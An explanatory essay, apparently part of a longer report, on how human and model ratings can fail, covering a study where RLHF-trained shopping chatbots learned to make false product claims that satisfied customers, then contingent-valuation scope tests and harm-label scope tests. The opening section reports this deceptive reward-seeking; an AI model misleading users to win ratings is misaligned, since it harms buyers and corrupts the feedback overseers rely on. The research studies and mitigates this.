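To train the chatbots, Liang and colleagues had a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer. For each of 10,000 training pairs, it read conversations with two shops and picked the more satisfying one. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose and their utility fell. By the end, one chatbot's customers averaged 0.97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and −0.71 for utility. Because only a wrong purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of them must have bought a product without the feature they required.

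The chatbot had learned to exaggerate because RLHF rewards whatever makes the customer prefer the conversation, and a customer who can't check the resolution is happiest when the chatbot promises 8K at a low price.

Liang and colleagues' remedy, hindsight simulation, delays the customer's judgment. The simulated customer first makes a purchase, a language model simulates what happens next, and the customer compares the shops only after learning whether the product met the requirement. A false promise still leads to a purchase but no longer gets a good rating. With this feedback, the same type of chatbot reached an average utility of 0.18, while satisfaction fell to 0.41. Utility was still 0.12 when the researchers used the small chatbot model itself to simulate outcomes, so the simulator need not be very good. They argue that a simulator's errors do little harm as long as they don't depend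 on what the chatbot tells the customer, because the chatbot then gains nothing by lying.

Raters with hindsight see only the outcomes that the simulation includes. In the main version, customers learned only about the product they bought. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer overpaid but was still satisfied. A shop is also unusually easy to simulate, because a purchase can be judged against a list of features. For advice about a divorce or a career, the simulator would have to predict years of consequences, and raters might mark down a sound decision because the simulated future happened to go badly. Averaging over many simulated futures would reduce that problem.

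### What people said before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 online participants, half with each chatbot. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked questions from a short menu, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product or return it.

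| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to anyone who collects labels. People rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the more honest one, so their immediate ratings would not have trained a reward model to score honesty higher. Among users of the misleading chatbot, the researchers found no significant correlation between the immediate rating and true utility.

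The human ratings also partly answer the objection that a model, not a person, supplied the training feedback. To check the model against people, the researchers had 30 participants each compare two shops in ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. But ten agreements out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 75%, and a majority vote doesn't show how many people disagreed. The participants' ratings of the finished chatbots are stronger evidence that the misleading one would have fooled human raters too.

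But the participants could not check the chatbot's claims, unlike real shoppers, who can quickly look up a television. The experiment shows what can happen when raters depend entirely on the AI for information, and the gap should be smaller where they can verify what it tells them. Both chatbots in the human study were also versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024.

Nobody in this study bought a real television, so the ratings were equally hypothetical before and after the outcome. A lack of stakes therefore can't explain why the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. The chatbot had misled participants into a wrong forecast, which they corrected when they learned the truth.

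### Separating the sources of error

A label can miss the user's real interest because the rater has nothing at stake, wrongly predicts what the response will lead to, or is answering for someone unlike herself. The first problem corresponds to what economists call hypothetical bias. The other two can occur even when the rater's answers have real consequences.

The customer in the television example would have chosen B even if he had been spending $1,010 of his own money, because he believed it had 8K resolution. His purchase would have confirmed his earlier rating, and an auditor who used real payment as the benchmark would have found no bias. This seriously limits the economists' method when an AI model supplies the information people act on. Survey researchers usually control what respondents learn about a river, whereas a chatbot in training can learn to say whatever raises its score.

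Higher stakes can help indirectly if they make a rater check the facts, but only if she has a way to check them. Telling her about outcomes, however, doesn't make her care about them. A rater who knows that a refusal will make a nurse lose an hour may still prefer the refusal, because the rater doesn't lose any time herself.

Even a careful, well-informed rater can choose wrongly for someone else. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. They agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant and are certain to get one at the mediocre one. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the sure table. If Nate labels recommendations for Kate according to his own attitude to risk, he will prefer the wrong one for her, even though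 he has made no mistake about the restaurants or the odds.

How serious this is depends on what the AI model is for. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish an AI agent that represents the user, and should copy her attitude to risk, from a ready-made tool whose attitude the developer sets or limits. Kate's own choice is the benchmark for an agent that represents her, but the developer of a ready-made tool has to justify its level of risk on grounds other than either diner's preference.

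An auditor can estimate each error by changing one condition at a time. Suppose 70% of ordinary raters prefer an upbeat but inaccurate product recommendation to an accurate one. In a second group, raters receive the product that their preferred response recommends, and 66% choose the upbeat one. A third group has no stakes but learns the product's true features before judging, and only 20% choose it. The lack of stakes then accounts for 4 points and raters' wrong forecasts about the product for 50, so the developer should spend money on better information before incentives. A fourth group with both stakes and information would show whether the two effects are additive. They may not be if stakes prompt raters to check the product's features themselves.

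To measure the error that comes from raters answering for users, the auditor needs labels from the users themselves, collected with the same information and stakes as the raters had. Asking real customers to rate their conversations on the spot would not be enough, because they would be judging for themselves but could still wrongly believe that the television had 8K resolution. If informed users still disagree with informed raters, the remedy is to recruit raters who resemble the users or to tell raters more about the person who asked.

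## How economists test whether values respond to quantity

When economists have no real payments to compare people's answers with, they can still check whether the answers are consistent with one another. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) say in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that such answers need at least some internal consistency before anyone can trust them. The best-known check is the scope test, which compares what people would pay for different amounts of the same good. If people would pay no more for ten clean lakes than for one, something may be wrong with the answers or the question.

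### External and internal tests

In an internal test, the same people value one lake and then ten. In an external test, one random group values one lake and another group values ten, and neither group knows about the other question.

Carson (1997) reports in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that people nearly always pass internal tests. Critics reply that this proves little, because someone who has just offered $40 for one lake can see that they ought to offer more for ten, and may add a few dollars to be consistent without thinking about the lakes. Arrow and colleagues rejected internal tests for a similar reason.

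Carson's counterexample is a survey about Mono Lake in California. Respondents valued a first rise in the water level highly and a second rise even more, but they valued a third much less because it would topple many of the lake's famous rock towers. These respondents were clearly not just adding money for more water, but people in other surveys may still add a few dollars to be consistent.

External tests are harder to pass, partly because each person sees only one quantity and has nothing to compare it with. Shoppers, by contrast, can usually compare alternatives before they choose.

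Comparing separate groups can also be much less precise than asking the same people to value both quantities. Suppose payments vary between people with a standard deviation of $150. If one group of 280 people values the smaller quantity and another 280 value the larger, the difference between their averages has a margin of error of about $25. If the same 280 people value both, and the extra amount each would pay for the larger quantity has a standard deviation of $30, the margin of error is less than $4.

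### The bird study

After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, Exxon expected the government to use contingent valuation to claim damages for lost passive use value, so it hired economists at the nonprofit Research Triangle Institute to test the method. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) wanted a less emotional subject than the spill, so they chose waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States, where migratory waterfowl land and die. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the scope test easily.

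Shoppers at two malls in Atlanta filled in a questionnaire about a proposed rule that would require owners to cover the ponds with wire netting. They stated the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to save a certain number of birds. The team randomly assigned each shopper one of three numbers and also presented it as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route.

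| Birds saved per year | Share of all birds, as described | Mean | Median | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1 percent | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | less than 1 percent | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | about 2 percent | $88 | $25 | 281 |

The team found no statistically significant difference between any two groups.

Scope elasticity expresses this result as a single number, the percentage change in stated value for each one percent change in quantity. For two quantities Q₁ and Q₂ with values V₁ and V₂, it is

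E = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁).

From 2,000 to 200,000 birds, the elasticity is E = ln(88/80) / ln(100) = 0.095/4.605, or about 0.02. An elasticity of 1 would mean that value rises in proportion to quantity, so saving 100 times as many birds would be worth 100 times as much. At 0.5 it would be worth 10 times as much, and at 0.02 it is worth only 1.1 times as much. Given the spread of the answers, the margin of error runs from about −0.05 to 0.10, so the sample was large enough to rule out a strong response.

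The study has other weaknesses. Arrow and colleagues point out that respondents who read "much less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" may have considered the programs essentially the same. Carson objects that the shoppers were disproportionately young and filled in the questionnaire by themselves, and that a few very large answers distort the averages. Using data from which the researchers had trimmed the extreme answers, he found that payments rose significantly with the share of birds saved. But his equation predicts a rise only from about $48 to about $65, an elasticity of about 0.07. Carson admits that even the trimmed averages don't rise at every step, and that the study probably does support scope insensitivity.

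In another study that Exxon sponsored, Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who explained their thinking aloud. The three averages were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two highest answers, the averages rose steadily from $54 to $62 to $88, an elasticity of 0.11.

Desvousges and colleagues also ran a companion experiment, which attracted little attention. One group valued a program against small oil spills and another valued a program against all spills, and the values again hardly differed. Carson objects that the survey promised to prevent 90% of the damage from small spills but only 75% of the damage from large ones. But the larger program included everything in the smaller one, so it should still have been worth more.

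### Embedding and the reply to it

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised the problem five years before the spill. At a 1984 workshop, he presented a telephone survey in which Toronto residents were apparently willing to pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in those of Muskoka, a small part of the province. Critics of contingent valuation cited this example for years, although Kahneman never published a statistical test of it. Carson read the values off Kahneman's graph and found that residents would pay about 50% more for all of Ontario. This is more than "slightly", but still a weak response to the number of lakes. If Ontario had ten times as many lakes as Muskoka, the elasticity would be 0.18.

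In a later telephone survey, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, asked three groups about goods that were meant to fit inside one another. The first group stated a payment for environmental services, then said how much of it should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that to rescue equipment and personnel. The second group started with disaster preparedness and the third with rescue equipment. These were the average amounts:

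| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

In a study by Kahneman and Knetsch, one group valued rescue equipment at $123 by itself, while another valued the same equipment at $14 as part of a larger package. This effect, in which people value a good less when they consider it as part of something bigger, is called embedding. The three groups also gave similar answers to their first question ($136, $152 and $123), even though the goods differed greatly in breadth. Only this second comparison is a scope test. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for moral satisfaction, and would pay about the same amount for it whatever the cause.

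The economist Kerry Smith replied that the first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included the disaster program described to the second group. If so, $136 and $152 aren't values for a whole and its part. The objection applies less to the comparison between $152 and $123, where the broader good did get the higher value (the medians were $50 and $25).

Smith and most other economists accept that the value of the rescue equipment should fall when people have already paid for a larger package, since they have less money left and own some substitutes. Carson cites theoretical work suggesting that large drops should be common. But economic theory sets no limit on the drop, so the fall from $123 to $14 is consistent with the theory without confirming it. Embedding is therefore weaker evidence against stated values than a failed scope test.

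### The NOAA panel and the dispute over adequacy

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing the damage from oil spills. NOAA asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use in these assessments. The panel decided that a good survey could be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages, but it put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. The panel would judge a survey unreliable if the results showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult".

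The panel found the bird study striking. People may well care less about each additional bird, but it is hard to see why they would pay $80 for the first 2,000 and almost nothing for the next 198,000.

The 1993 report didn't specify how large a response is adequate, and many economists treated a statistically significant difference as a pass. Carson lists over 30 studies in which separate groups paid significantly more for a larger good, including 19 that involve substantial passive use value. His list shows that contingent valuation isn't always insensitive to scope, but it's less informative about how often surveys fail, because he was collecting passes and a study with several comparisons could qualify by passing one. Critics of the method were not persuaded, and the OECD recounts that in 2012 the economist Jerry Hausman called it "hopeless", partly because of scope insensitivity.

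A tiny difference can also be statistically significant if the sample is large enough. The panel clarified in a 1994 addendum that a survey fails if its values are "implausibly unresponsive" to scope, and called a purely statistical definition foolish (quoted in Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020, *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*).

Economists can't easily judge whether the size of a response to scope is plausible without knowing how much larger one good is than the other. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) reviewed the published scope tests and found only three studies in which anyone could assess the size of the response. They argued that the response in one of these was statistically significant but too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who had run that study, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test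 results* (2016) that the critics had misinterpreted it.

A statistically significant response to quantity isn't necessarily an adequate one. In a survey about American wilderness, for example, one group would pay an average of $29 to protect a single area, and another would pay $79 to protect all 57. Carson counts this as a clear pass. The single area contained about 10% of the land, so the elasticity is ln(79/29)/ln(10), or 0.44. Whether that is adequate depends on how much people should value the other 90%, which economic theory doesn't determine.

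Researchers have proposed different cutoffs for elasticity. Lopes and Kipperberg report that some accept any value reliably above zero, while others require 0.2 or 0.5. Theorists consider anything between 0 and 1 compatible with ordinary preferences. Whitehead, in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, treats plausible responsiveness as a matter of economic as well as statistical significance, and recommends elasticity as a practical way to assess it.

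An elasticity also depends on how researchers compute it. Lopes and Kipperberg analyzed a survey in which Norwegians said how much they would pay each year to prevent an oil spill off the Lofoten islands. The average rose with the size of the spill, from 1,086 kroner for the smallest to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 kroner for successively larger ones. Only the averages for the smallest and largest spills differed significantly from each other. The researchers report an elasticity of 0.27 between those two, but a method with fewer statistical assumptions gave 0.08.

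Part of the 0.27 comes from their formula, which divides each change by the average of the two amounts instead of using logarithms. The two formulas give similar results for small changes but not for large ones. For the bird study, their formula gives 0.05 and the logarithmic one gives 0.02. The Norwegian figures imply that the largest spill soiled at least 50 times as much coast as the smallest, so the logarithmic formula gives at most 0.14 instead of 0.27. A cutoff of 0.2 is therefore of little use unless every study uses the same formula.

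### The adding-up test

Desvousges, Mathews and Train favor a test that makes an exact prediction. For two improvements A and B, it requires that

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, given that A is in place and paid for).

Suppose a woman would pay at most $100 to clean up two rivers and at most $70 to clean up the first alone. If she pays $70 and the first river is cleaned, she is as well off as before. She should then be willing to pay at most $30 more for the second. If she would pay $50 for it, she should have been willing to pay $120 for both.

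One test checks whether the values people give for the parts of a program add up to their value for the whole. The amount a person would pay to clean two rivers should equal what she would pay to clean the first, plus what she would then pay to clean the second once the first is clean and paid for. This holds even if she values the second river much less, so diminishing interest can't explain a failure. If people instead offer about $70 for any river program, the parts will add up to $140, but they will offer only $70 for the whole.

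In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (2015), Desvousges, Mathews and Train applied the test to a package of water quality improvements. They asked about each part as an addition to the earlier ones, and followed recommended procedures for making truthful answers the respondents' best strategy. The values given for the parts did not add up to the value given for the whole package, so the survey failed the test.

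John Whitehead, an economist who has defended contingent valuation throughout the dispute, reanalyzed their data in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*. He reports that support did not always fall as the price rose, and that too many people still said yes at the highest prices. Averages estimated from such data are unstable because they depend on what the researcher assumes about people who would pay even more. Using three other standard methods, he found no significant difference between the whole and the sum of its parts in two cases. This weakens the original result but doesn't show that the survey passed the test, since noisy data can also hide a real difference.

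Desvousges, Mathews and Train said in 2020 that Whitehead had made twelve mistakes. Whitehead (2024) accepts one, says that correcting it does not change his conclusions, and defends most of the other eleven as standard practice. He also argues that their survey did not implement the test as the theory requires.

The test is difficult to run properly because respondents who value the second river have to imagine that the first is already clean and that they have paid for it. If they forget the payment, they will answer as if they had more money than the formula allows. A failure can therefore result from a confusing survey as well as from inconsistent preferences.

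### The Deepwater Horizon survey

The survey on the BP oil spill, which took more than three years to develop and produced the $17.2 billion estimate, included an external scope test. Half of the respondents heard a list of injuries that covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The others heard a longer list that added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

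Support for the prevention program was higher with the longer list at all five tax amounts, by 2 to 6 percentage points. The estimated average payment was $136 per household for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one. The standard errors of these estimates are $6.34 and $6.87, so the $17 difference has a standard error of about $9. If people valued the two lists equally, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

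The survey passed, but nobody can say whether a 12.5% increase is adequate, because the two lists have no common unit and the elasticity formula requires a quantity. The elasticity would be 0.65 if the added injuries made the total harm 20% larger, but only 0.17 if they doubled it.

### Why values may not respond

Lopes and Kipperberg found 13 explanations for scope insensitivity in the environmental literature. Most of the debate concerns five, which predict different patterns.

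| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Satiation: people soon have as much of the good as they want | Values rise at small quantities and then level off, and an adding-up test passes |
| Moral satisfaction: people pay for the feeling of having helped | Values follow how good it feels to contribute, and private goods don't show the problem |
| Mental image: people judge a typical case and neglect the number of cases | Values change with the kind of harm but not the count, even on scales without money |
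| Disbelief: people doubt that the larger program would work | Values respond to quantity once researchers account for those doubts |
| Poor survey design: people misunderstand what they are valuing | Failures are concentrated in hasty surveys and disappear after a redesign |

Satiation sometimes explains why people won't pay more for a larger quantity. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study of giant panda conservation in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of land, but almost nothing for additional hectares once the total reached 200. For satiation to explain the bird study, people would have to be willing to pay $80 to save about 0.02% of the population and then lose interest in saving more.

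The evidence is less favorable to the moral satisfaction explanation. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results generally didn't fit the idea that people get a "warm glow" from taking part, or the idea that they treat the question as a request for a donation. Bishop (2018) adds that embedding occurs with private goods that offer no such glow, and even when people spend real money, so real stakes alone would not remove it.

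Kahneman later preferred a broader account. In *Economic preferences or attitude expressions*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue that a dollar answer expresses how strongly someone feels about an issue. A respondent might picture a bird soaked in oil and name an amount that matches her distress, and the picture is the same whether the question mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000. The paper applies the same account to jurors who set punitive damages, who aren't spending their own money and so can't be buying moral satisfaction with it. The account could also apply to raters who score harm without paying anything. As evidence, Kahneman and his coauthors note that dollar answers correlate highly with other ratings of the same issues. This fits the account well, but people with ordinary economic preferences would also tend to pay more for causes they rate as important.

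People can even value a larger program less than a smaller one if they doubt the larger one is achievable. In a Kentucky study that Carson describes, people valued saving all of the state's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they thought saving every farm was unrealistic. In the Norwegian survey, the elasticity rose from 0.27 to 0.41 when Lopes and Kipperberg accounted for how likely each respondent thought a spill was.

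Respondents can also doubt that two programs differ. If a survey says that buying a habitat will protect two of its five endangered species, they may reasonably assume that it will protect all five. They will then offer to pay as much as people who were told it will protect all five.

Carson blames poor survey design for most failures to find that values respond to quantity. He notes that these failures tend to come from surveys that use small samples, telephone calls or interviews in shopping malls. A pilot survey about toxic chemicals in fish found no difference in value between a partial and a complete information program, but a clearer version did. Such before-and-after comparisons are good evidence that design was the problem, but calling a survey badly designed just because it failed would be circular.

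Several of these causes can operate in one survey, so researchers need follow-up questions to distinguish them. They can ask respondents to recall the quantity, to say how likely the program is to work, and to explain what they thought they were paying for. Respondents who can't recall the number of birds may not have noticed it. If respondents recall it correctly and believe the program would work, but still offer the same amount for different numbers of birds, they are more likely to be judging by an image or to have reached satiation.

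### What a pass or a failure justifies

Passing an external test shows that a survey's answers reflect the difference between the goods to some extent, but not that the difference in value is the right size or that respondents reacted to quantity. The longer Deepwater Horizon list added new kinds of animals, so a respondent who ignored the numbers but reacted to the mention of dolphins could have helped the survey pass. To isolate the effect of quantity, researchers should change only the number, use at least three widely spaced levels, and report the elasticity with its margin of error.

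The meaning of a failed test depends on that margin. If it runs from −0.1 to 0.9, the test was too weak to support any conclusion. If it is narrow and close to zero, as in the bird study, researchers shouldn't use the answers to put a value on each unit. In that study, $80 per household for 2,000 birds works out to 4 cents per bird, while $88 for 200,000 birds works out to 0.044 cents. A court that used the first figure would award about 90 times as much per bird as one that used the second.

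Answers that fail a scope test may still show which kinds of damage people care about most. They also don't prove that people are indifferent to the number of birds, since the same people might respond strongly if they saw two numbers side by side.

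## Testing harm labels for sensitivity to magnitude

Harm labels don't include prices, but an auditor can test them much as economists test surveys, by changing the amount of harm and checking whether the score changes. The auditor must first define "amount of harm". Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a canteen manager that she can serve rice left out overnight. The harm depends on how many people eat the rice, how likely each of them is to fall ill, how bad the illness is and how long it lasts.

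These magnitudes can offset one another. If 40 people eat the rice, each has a 50% chance of falling ill and the illness lasts two days, the expected harm is 40 × 0.5 × 2 = 40 days of illness. If 400 people eat it and each has a 5% chance of the same illness, the expected harm is again 40 days. A rater who gives both cases the same score may be reasoning correctly, even though ten times as many people are at risk in the second.

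Some scales combine these magnitudes into one score, which hides the number of victims. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a five-point scale for an AI judge, on which 4 means that a response "enables violence or large-scale harm". Helping someone assault one person and helping someone defraud thousands can both score 4, even if the judge notices the difference. Other researchers record the magnitudes separately. In *Farsight* (2024), which tested a tool that helps developers anticipate harms, raters scored each harm's likelihood and severity in two questions. The incident data in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) have a separate field for the number of people affected.

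Asking about each magnitude separately doesn't help much if they always rise together. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) used a language model to rate 135 real dilemmas from Reddit, and dropped the ratings of reversibility and type of harm partly because they largely duplicated severity. Auditors who rely on naturally occurring prompts will have the same problem, so they need prompts written to differ in only one respect.

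### What the PluriHarms ratings show

PluriHarms, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores, contains prompts with planned levels of harm. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) started with 5,692 prompts and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign (0.0) to unambiguously harmful (1.0). An algorithm then picked 150 of these 62,612 prompts, favoring the middle of the range, where people disagree most. Each of the 100 raters scored all 150 on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 and a request for help trafficking children across borders as an example of a 100.

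The intended levels and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59, so raters tended to give higher scores to prompts intended to be more harmful. But this doesn't test sensitivity to scope, because the language model assigned levels by general harmfulness rather than by a count of victims or anything else. A prompt at 0.8 may differ from one at 0.4 in the act, the intention and the wording. The final set also has at most two versions of any original prompt, so most comparisons are between different subjects. A rater who reacted to violent words and ignored every number could still produce this correlation.

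A rank correlation does not measure the size of a response. If average scores rose from 50 to 51 to 52 as the intended level rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, the correlation would still be 1.

Li and colleagues also found that scores were higher for prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime, and lower for those involving psychological or social harm, after controlling for the prompts' other features. All the features together explained 27% of the variation in scores. Raters evidently respond to the kind of harm, and give more weight to imminent, tangible dangers. They may be undervaluing psychological harm, or the psychological harms in these prompts may have been milder. It's unclear which, because there is no independent measure of how severe each harm was.

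### Two measures of responsiveness to severity

Without such a measure, an auditor can still compare a rater's scores with a reference that divides items into safe and unsafe. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes two metrics for this comparison. The reference can come from trained raters who follow written guidelines, or from the scores of the other untrained raters, split at a threshold.

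Imagine two raters who score the same 400 responses from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The reference calls 200 of them unsafe.

| Score | Rater A: responses | of which unsafe | Rater B: responses | of which unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 | 80 | 24 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| 3 | 80 | 56 | 50 | 45 |
| 4 | 80 | 72 | 50 | 45 |

Monotonic precision area measures whether each step up the scale means a greater chance that the response is unsafe. For Rater A, the unsafe share at each score is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The calculation compares the share at each score with the shares at all lower scores and adds up the differences:

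- Score 1: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2
- Score 2: (0.5 − 0.1) + (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.6
- Score 3: 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2
- Score 4: 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.0

The total is 4.0 out of a possible 6 on a five-point scale, so Rater A's result is 4/6, or 0.67. For Rater B, the unsafe share jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at score 1 and then stays there. Each score above 0 contributes 0.8, which gives 3.2/6, or 0.53. If the share falls as the score rises, the calculation compares later scores with the highest share so far, which penalizes the reversal.

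Weighted recall area is the chance that a rater gives a randomly chosen unsafe response a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. For each score, the calculation multiplies the proportion of unsafe responses that received it by the proportion of safe responses that scored lower, then adds the products. Rater A gave 36% of the unsafe responses a score of 4 and 96% of the safe ones a lower score, which contributes 0.36 × 0.96 = 0.35. The products for the other scores bring Rater A's total to 0.75. Rater B's total is 0.84.

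Rater B is therefore better at separating safe from unsafe, but her scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable. An auditor who looked only at an ordinary measure of agreement would prefer her and would not notice this problem. In Mishra and colleagues' data, such measures mostly tracked weighted recall area and did not reflect what the other metric measured.

But monotonic precision area doesn't fully measure gradation either. A rater gets a perfect 1 if every response she rates 0, 1 or 2 is safe according to the reference and every response she rates 3 or 4 is unsafe, even though her distinction between 3 and 4 then doesn't help predict the reference label. And if the reference labels a response unsafe whether it would injure one person or a thousand, a rater who notices the difference scores no higher on either metric.

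Mishra and colleagues applied both metrics to harm scores, from 0 to 4, that people of different ethnicities, ages and genders had given to AI-generated images. With trained experts as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area, though they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups. With the rest of the crowd as the reference, the same scores placed Black groups lowest on both metrics. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines may cover harms to marginalized groups that the wider crowd tends to overlook.

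The ranking also depends on the type of content. Compared with the experts, Latinx raters had the lowest monotonic precision area for sexual images (0.34, versus 0.41 to 0.45 for the other ethnic groups), but they and Black raters were the most responsive to bias. A second dataset contained 107,620 online comments scored for toxicity and used the crowd's ratings as the reference. There, groups for whom religion is important had lower monotonic precision area, and raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two metrics combined.

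A low result therefore means that a group's scores disagree with the chosen standard, and the standard may be wrong. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the metrics to exclude groups and recommend selecting the most responsive raters within every group. Even this selection could remove raters who see a harm that the guidelines omit.

Harm scores can also respond to things other than harm. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) studied 637 raters of AI-generated images and found that they often mentioned poor image quality and visual distortions when explaining why an image was harmful. About 79% of raters also gave higher average scores when asked how harmful others would find the images than when asked how harmful they themselves found the images.

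### When more victims seem less serious

In some experiments outside AI, people judged an act less severely when it harmed more people, which is worse than being insensitive to the number of victims. Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell called this the scope-severity paradox in 2010. Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox* describes their first experiment, in which 60 people read about a financial adviser who had cheated his clients. Those who read about 3 victims considered the crime more serious than those who read about 30 did. The 3-victim group also described a typical victim in more detail, which Nordgren and McDonnell took as a sign that this group had pictured the victims more vividly.

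In a second experiment, participants judged a company that had sold tainted food. They judged it more harshly when they saw one victim's photograph, name and occupation. According to Cognition and Culture, this removed the paradox, but participants now recommended the same punishment however many people had fallen ill.

Nordgren and McDonnell then examined 133 American jury cases from 2000 to 2009 in which someone had negligently exposed people to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mold, according to Kellogg School of Management's *The 'scope-severity paradox'* (2010). Juries awarded lower damages when more people were affected. Kellogg refers to total damages and Cognition and Culture to punitive damages, which matters because a jury can award less in punitive damages and still award more overall.

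The court cases are also weaker evidence than the experiments because nobody assigned the number of victims at random. The science writer Ben Goldacre, quoted in TUC's *multiple killers face lower penalties*, suggested that companies that harm many people may be larger, with better lawyers and more deniable lines of responsibility. He still thought empathy probably played a part.

The first experiment had only 30 people in each group, so a difference had to reach about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. A published result from a study this small is therefore likely to exaggerate the true effect. No one seems to have published an attempt to directly replicate the 2010 experiments, but psychologists have had trouble reproducing the related finding that people are more generous to a single identified victim.

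*A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved* (Konis, Haran and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar experiment, in which 127 people read about a dentist who went fishing and postponed the appointments of 1, 3 or 10 patients in pain. On a scale from 0 to 10, support for suspending or suing the dentist averaged 5.7 for one patient, 3.2 for three and 4.2 for ten. The difference between three and ten was not significant, so what seems to matter is whether there was one victim or several. The dentist could also have treated a single patient before leaving, which makes his choice look worse in that case.

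Konis and colleagues also asked for the smallest acceptable compensation for each patient. The averages were $2,562 for one patient, $981 each for three and $1,444 each for ten, which imply totals of $2,562, $2,943 and $14,444. The participants valued each patient's suffering less when others shared it, but the implied total still rose, more than fivefold between one patient and ten. An auditor who read the per-patient answers as judgments of the whole harm would find them paradoxical, but they would look fairly sensible once multiplied by the number of patients.

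In a follow-up, 91 people considered a careless financial adviser whose clients each lost $2,500. They rated the effect on each client at 6.3 out of 10 when there was one client and 5.6 on average when there were five. This experiment avoids the dentist's problem, because the adviser could have prevented the loss just as easily in every version. But participants again rated the effect on each victim rather than the total. Someone who labels a response on a scale marked only "harmful" may also be thinking of one typical victim, so the question in a scope test has to refer explicitly to the total harm.

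### A scope test for harm labels

No published study appears to have changed only the number of people harmed and measured the effect on human harm labels or on a reward model's scores. The closest is Müller's *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). Thirty-three participants watched sequences of ten images in which a simulated AI highlighted people near railway tracks, and rated its performance from 0 to 100. Müller expected more mistakes to lower the ratings, but they averaged 55.5 when mistakes affected three of the ten images, 56.1 when they affected four to nine, and 57.8 when they affected all ten. The ratings depended most on where the people in the images stood relative to the tracks, which the instructions said the AI could not take into account.

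This result looks like insensitivity, but the sequences also differed in content, and the number of affected images is more like the duration of an error than a number of victims. Tests of AI models are also indirect evidence. Most models in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) responded to the number of lives at stake in written dilemmas, while those in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) responded only weakly to amounts of money rated one at a time.

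The canteen example could serve as a direct test. Every rater reads the same exchange, except that the canteen serves 4, 40 or 400 people. The text states that everyone who eats the rice will vomit for two days and then recover fully, which holds probability, severity and duration constant. The rater then answers: "Counting everyone affected, how much harm would result if the manager followed this advice?"

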